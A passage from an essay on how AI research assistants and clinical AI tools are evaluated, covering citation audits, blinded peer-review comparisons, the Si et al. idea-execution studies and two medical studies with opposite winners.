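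Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on which AI search or research product was tested. In the deep research products, 74.6% of You.com's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's were unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true, and the language model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. On questions where people disagree, the evaluation software classed 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode as one-sided, and 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. A rater who already shares a report's opinion could easily miss that it is one-sided.

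King and Worthington collected preferences and also audited the reviews' claims. A language model compared statements in each review with the paper it described, without being given the reviewer's identity. It counted a statement as wrong only if the paper contradicted it, for example when a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks but Section 5 contained them.

| | Human reviews | Claude, without web search |
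|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 956 | 1,039 |
| Statements judged wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one error | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The software's checks seem to have been reliable. According to Sina, people repeated 90 of them and agreed with 87. In the other three, the software had wrongly marked Claude's statements as errors. The software also caught all 258 false statements the researchers had planted.

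The audit makes the preference results more convincing because it shows that Claude's reviews didn't win by confidently inventing problems. But the audit covered the reviews Claude wrote without web search, while the 132 wins went to the version with search. For that version, the researchers ran a narrower check and found that all 651 works it cited existed.

An audit of this kind also misses errors of judgment. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer reviews, scientists judged the best-rated human reviewers to be right more often than the AI reviewers. The AI models in that study were older, but the scientists were also judging something different from what the audit checks. A reviewer can describe a method accurately and still be wrong to call it unsuitable, and the audit would pass that criticism even though a specialist might reject it. It would also pass vague criticism, since no paper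 contradicts the statement that its theory "could be clearer".

Ideally, a study of AI research assistants should have one group of experts rate whole reports and another check a random sample of claims from each report, with neither group knowing which system wrote it. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one with 80% power takes about 435 claims per system, and more if errors cluster in particular reports. The second group should also record how serious each error is, because an invented trial result is worse than a wrong publication year.

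### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers improved after their authors read the reviews. Most rating studies also stop before anyone acts on the rated work, but two studies of research ideas show how much can change when someone does.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were by AI.

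Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility. The study was carefully designed, although most of the human participants thought of their idea during the study, so it was not necessarily their best.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

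Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap found in the first study, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures. Their lead is uncertain because there were only 43 projects. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is better established, because it comes from comparing scores for the same ideas before and after the projects.

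A proposal can sound original because nobody has yet found out that the method doesn't work or that the experiment needs data that don't exist. Its reviewers have to imagine the results that reviewers of a finished paper can see. Reviewers probably also applied somewhat different standards to proposals and papers, since weak experiments can lower a paper's rating even when the idea is good. Random assignment means that neither set of ideas should have had better researchers on average, although in a study of this size one set could still have had better researchers by chance.

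The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so these results are a poor guide to current systems' ideas. They are still good evidence that blinded experts can prefer one set of proposals and then change their minds when they see how the projects turn out. Ratings of a report that recommends an experiment can change in the same way once the experiment is run, whereas ratings of a summary of existing research depend much less on what happens later.

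Outcome studies are expensive, but they don't always need 100 hours per person. A service like rapidPeer could randomly give some authors a human review, some an AI review and some both. Editors could then compare each revised paper with its first draft. That would show which kinds of review improve papers, and it would cost little more than the service already spends on reviewers.

### Two medical studies with opposite winners

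Even if a system's lead is real and its reports are accurate and useful, it may lose on someone else's questions. Feng and colleagues found a specialised clinical tool ahead of three general models, but acknowledged that another team had found general models ahead of specialised tools, including that one.

That study is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, the month Feng and colleagues collected their ratings. The table compares the two expert evaluations, using Feng and colleagues' description of the Vishwanath study.

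| | Feng and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | OpenEvidence | General models, on several dimensions |
| Source of questions | OpenEvidence users | Users of an organisation's ChatGPT |
| Raters | 149 physicians in 36 states | 12 physicians at one institution |
| Specialists matched to questions | Yes | Not as far as is known |
| Judgment | Which of two answers is better | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale with set criteria |
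| Company connection | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians | The questions came from users of an OpenAI product |

In both studies, the product that won was the one whose users had supplied the questions, which could easily explain part of the conflict. Physicians may use OpenEvidence for quick treatment questions and ChatGPT for other work, and each company has good reason to tune its product to the questions its users ask.

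But the questions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because the two teams found opposite winners even on questions from the same benchmark, OpenAI's HealthBench. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy on those questions, though by less than on the others. In the first version of Vishwanath and colleagues' study, the general models did better on HealthBench.

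The scoring method is a likelier explanation for that. HealthBench normally awards points for meeting criteria that physicians wrote in advance, so answers that mention everything on the list score higher. Feng and colleagues' physicians could prefer a well-sourced answer that left some of those items out. Most of their preferences were also mild, and a different set of criteria could more easily reverse a mild preference than a strong one. If only "much better" verdicts count as wins and losses, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy falls from 24.7 points to 9.6.

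The systems had changed as well. The first version of Vishwanath and colleagues' paper, posted on 1 December 2025, included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the general models. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence as it was on 15 June 2026, against newer models. OpenEvidence may have improved faster than its rivals between the two studies. Feng and colleagues also gave the general models little prompting, and better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

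The number of raters is a weak explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. Twelve raters produce a noisier result than 149, but noise doesn't systematically raise the ratings of general models. Twelve physicians from one institution could share a taste for a certain kind of answer, which would bias the ratings. OpenEvidence's role in the other study is a reasonable cause for suspicion, though OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account.

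Other researchers have criticised the earlier study directly. One reviewer of its first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design and conclusions, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The authors revised the paper before publication, so some of these criticisms may no longer apply. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites what is evidently a later reply. According to the reply's title, limited benchmarks "constrain the conclusions".

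Another panel could settle part of the dispute by scoring the answers that Feng and colleagues have published, one at a time, on the four-point scale. If the general models scored higher, the scoring method would explain much of the conflict. If OpenEvidence still scored higher, the questions or the versions would be the likelier cause. The reverse test, with head-to-head comparisons on the ChatGPT questions, would require Vishwanath and colleagues to release them, which they had not done when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper.

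Until then, a physician whose questions resemble those in Feng and colleagues' sample has some reason to prefer OpenEvidence. Neither study is a good basis for a general claim that specialised tools are better or worse than general models.

### How long a result lasts

Feng and colleagues sampled questions from 7 to 14 June 2026, and OpenEvidence emailed the physicians between 16 and 21 June. Despite this speed, the researchers describe their results as a snapshot and say that the cost of collecting new expert ratings makes it hard to keep up with the systems. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so a reader can't tell whether today's product is the one the physicians rated.

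Most studies take longer to publish. Vishwanath and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal more than six months after its first version. King and Worthington's paper on Claude Opus 4.8 was out of date almost immediately. Two days after it appeared, Turner asked a newer model, Opus 5.5, to review it.

People who run these studies can fairly argue that a six-month-old comparison is more useful than an advertisement to a buyer who has to choose now. This argument is good when the gap in ratings is large and an update is unlikely to remove its cause. For example, a system that wins because it has access to journals its rivals can't read will probably keep that advantage through several updates. But if it wins because its underlying model was the best available in June, a rival may have caught up by September.

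The defence is much weaker for small gaps. In Feng and colleagues' main analysis, Claude and Gemini scored within a point of each other on accuracy. That difference was no basis for choosing between them, even when the ratings were new.

A buyer can also update an old result with only about 50 new comparisons between the old winner and the latest version of its closest rival. That many would usually detect a 70% preference for either one. The questions should be new but of the same kind, because developers may have tuned their systems on questions that are already public.
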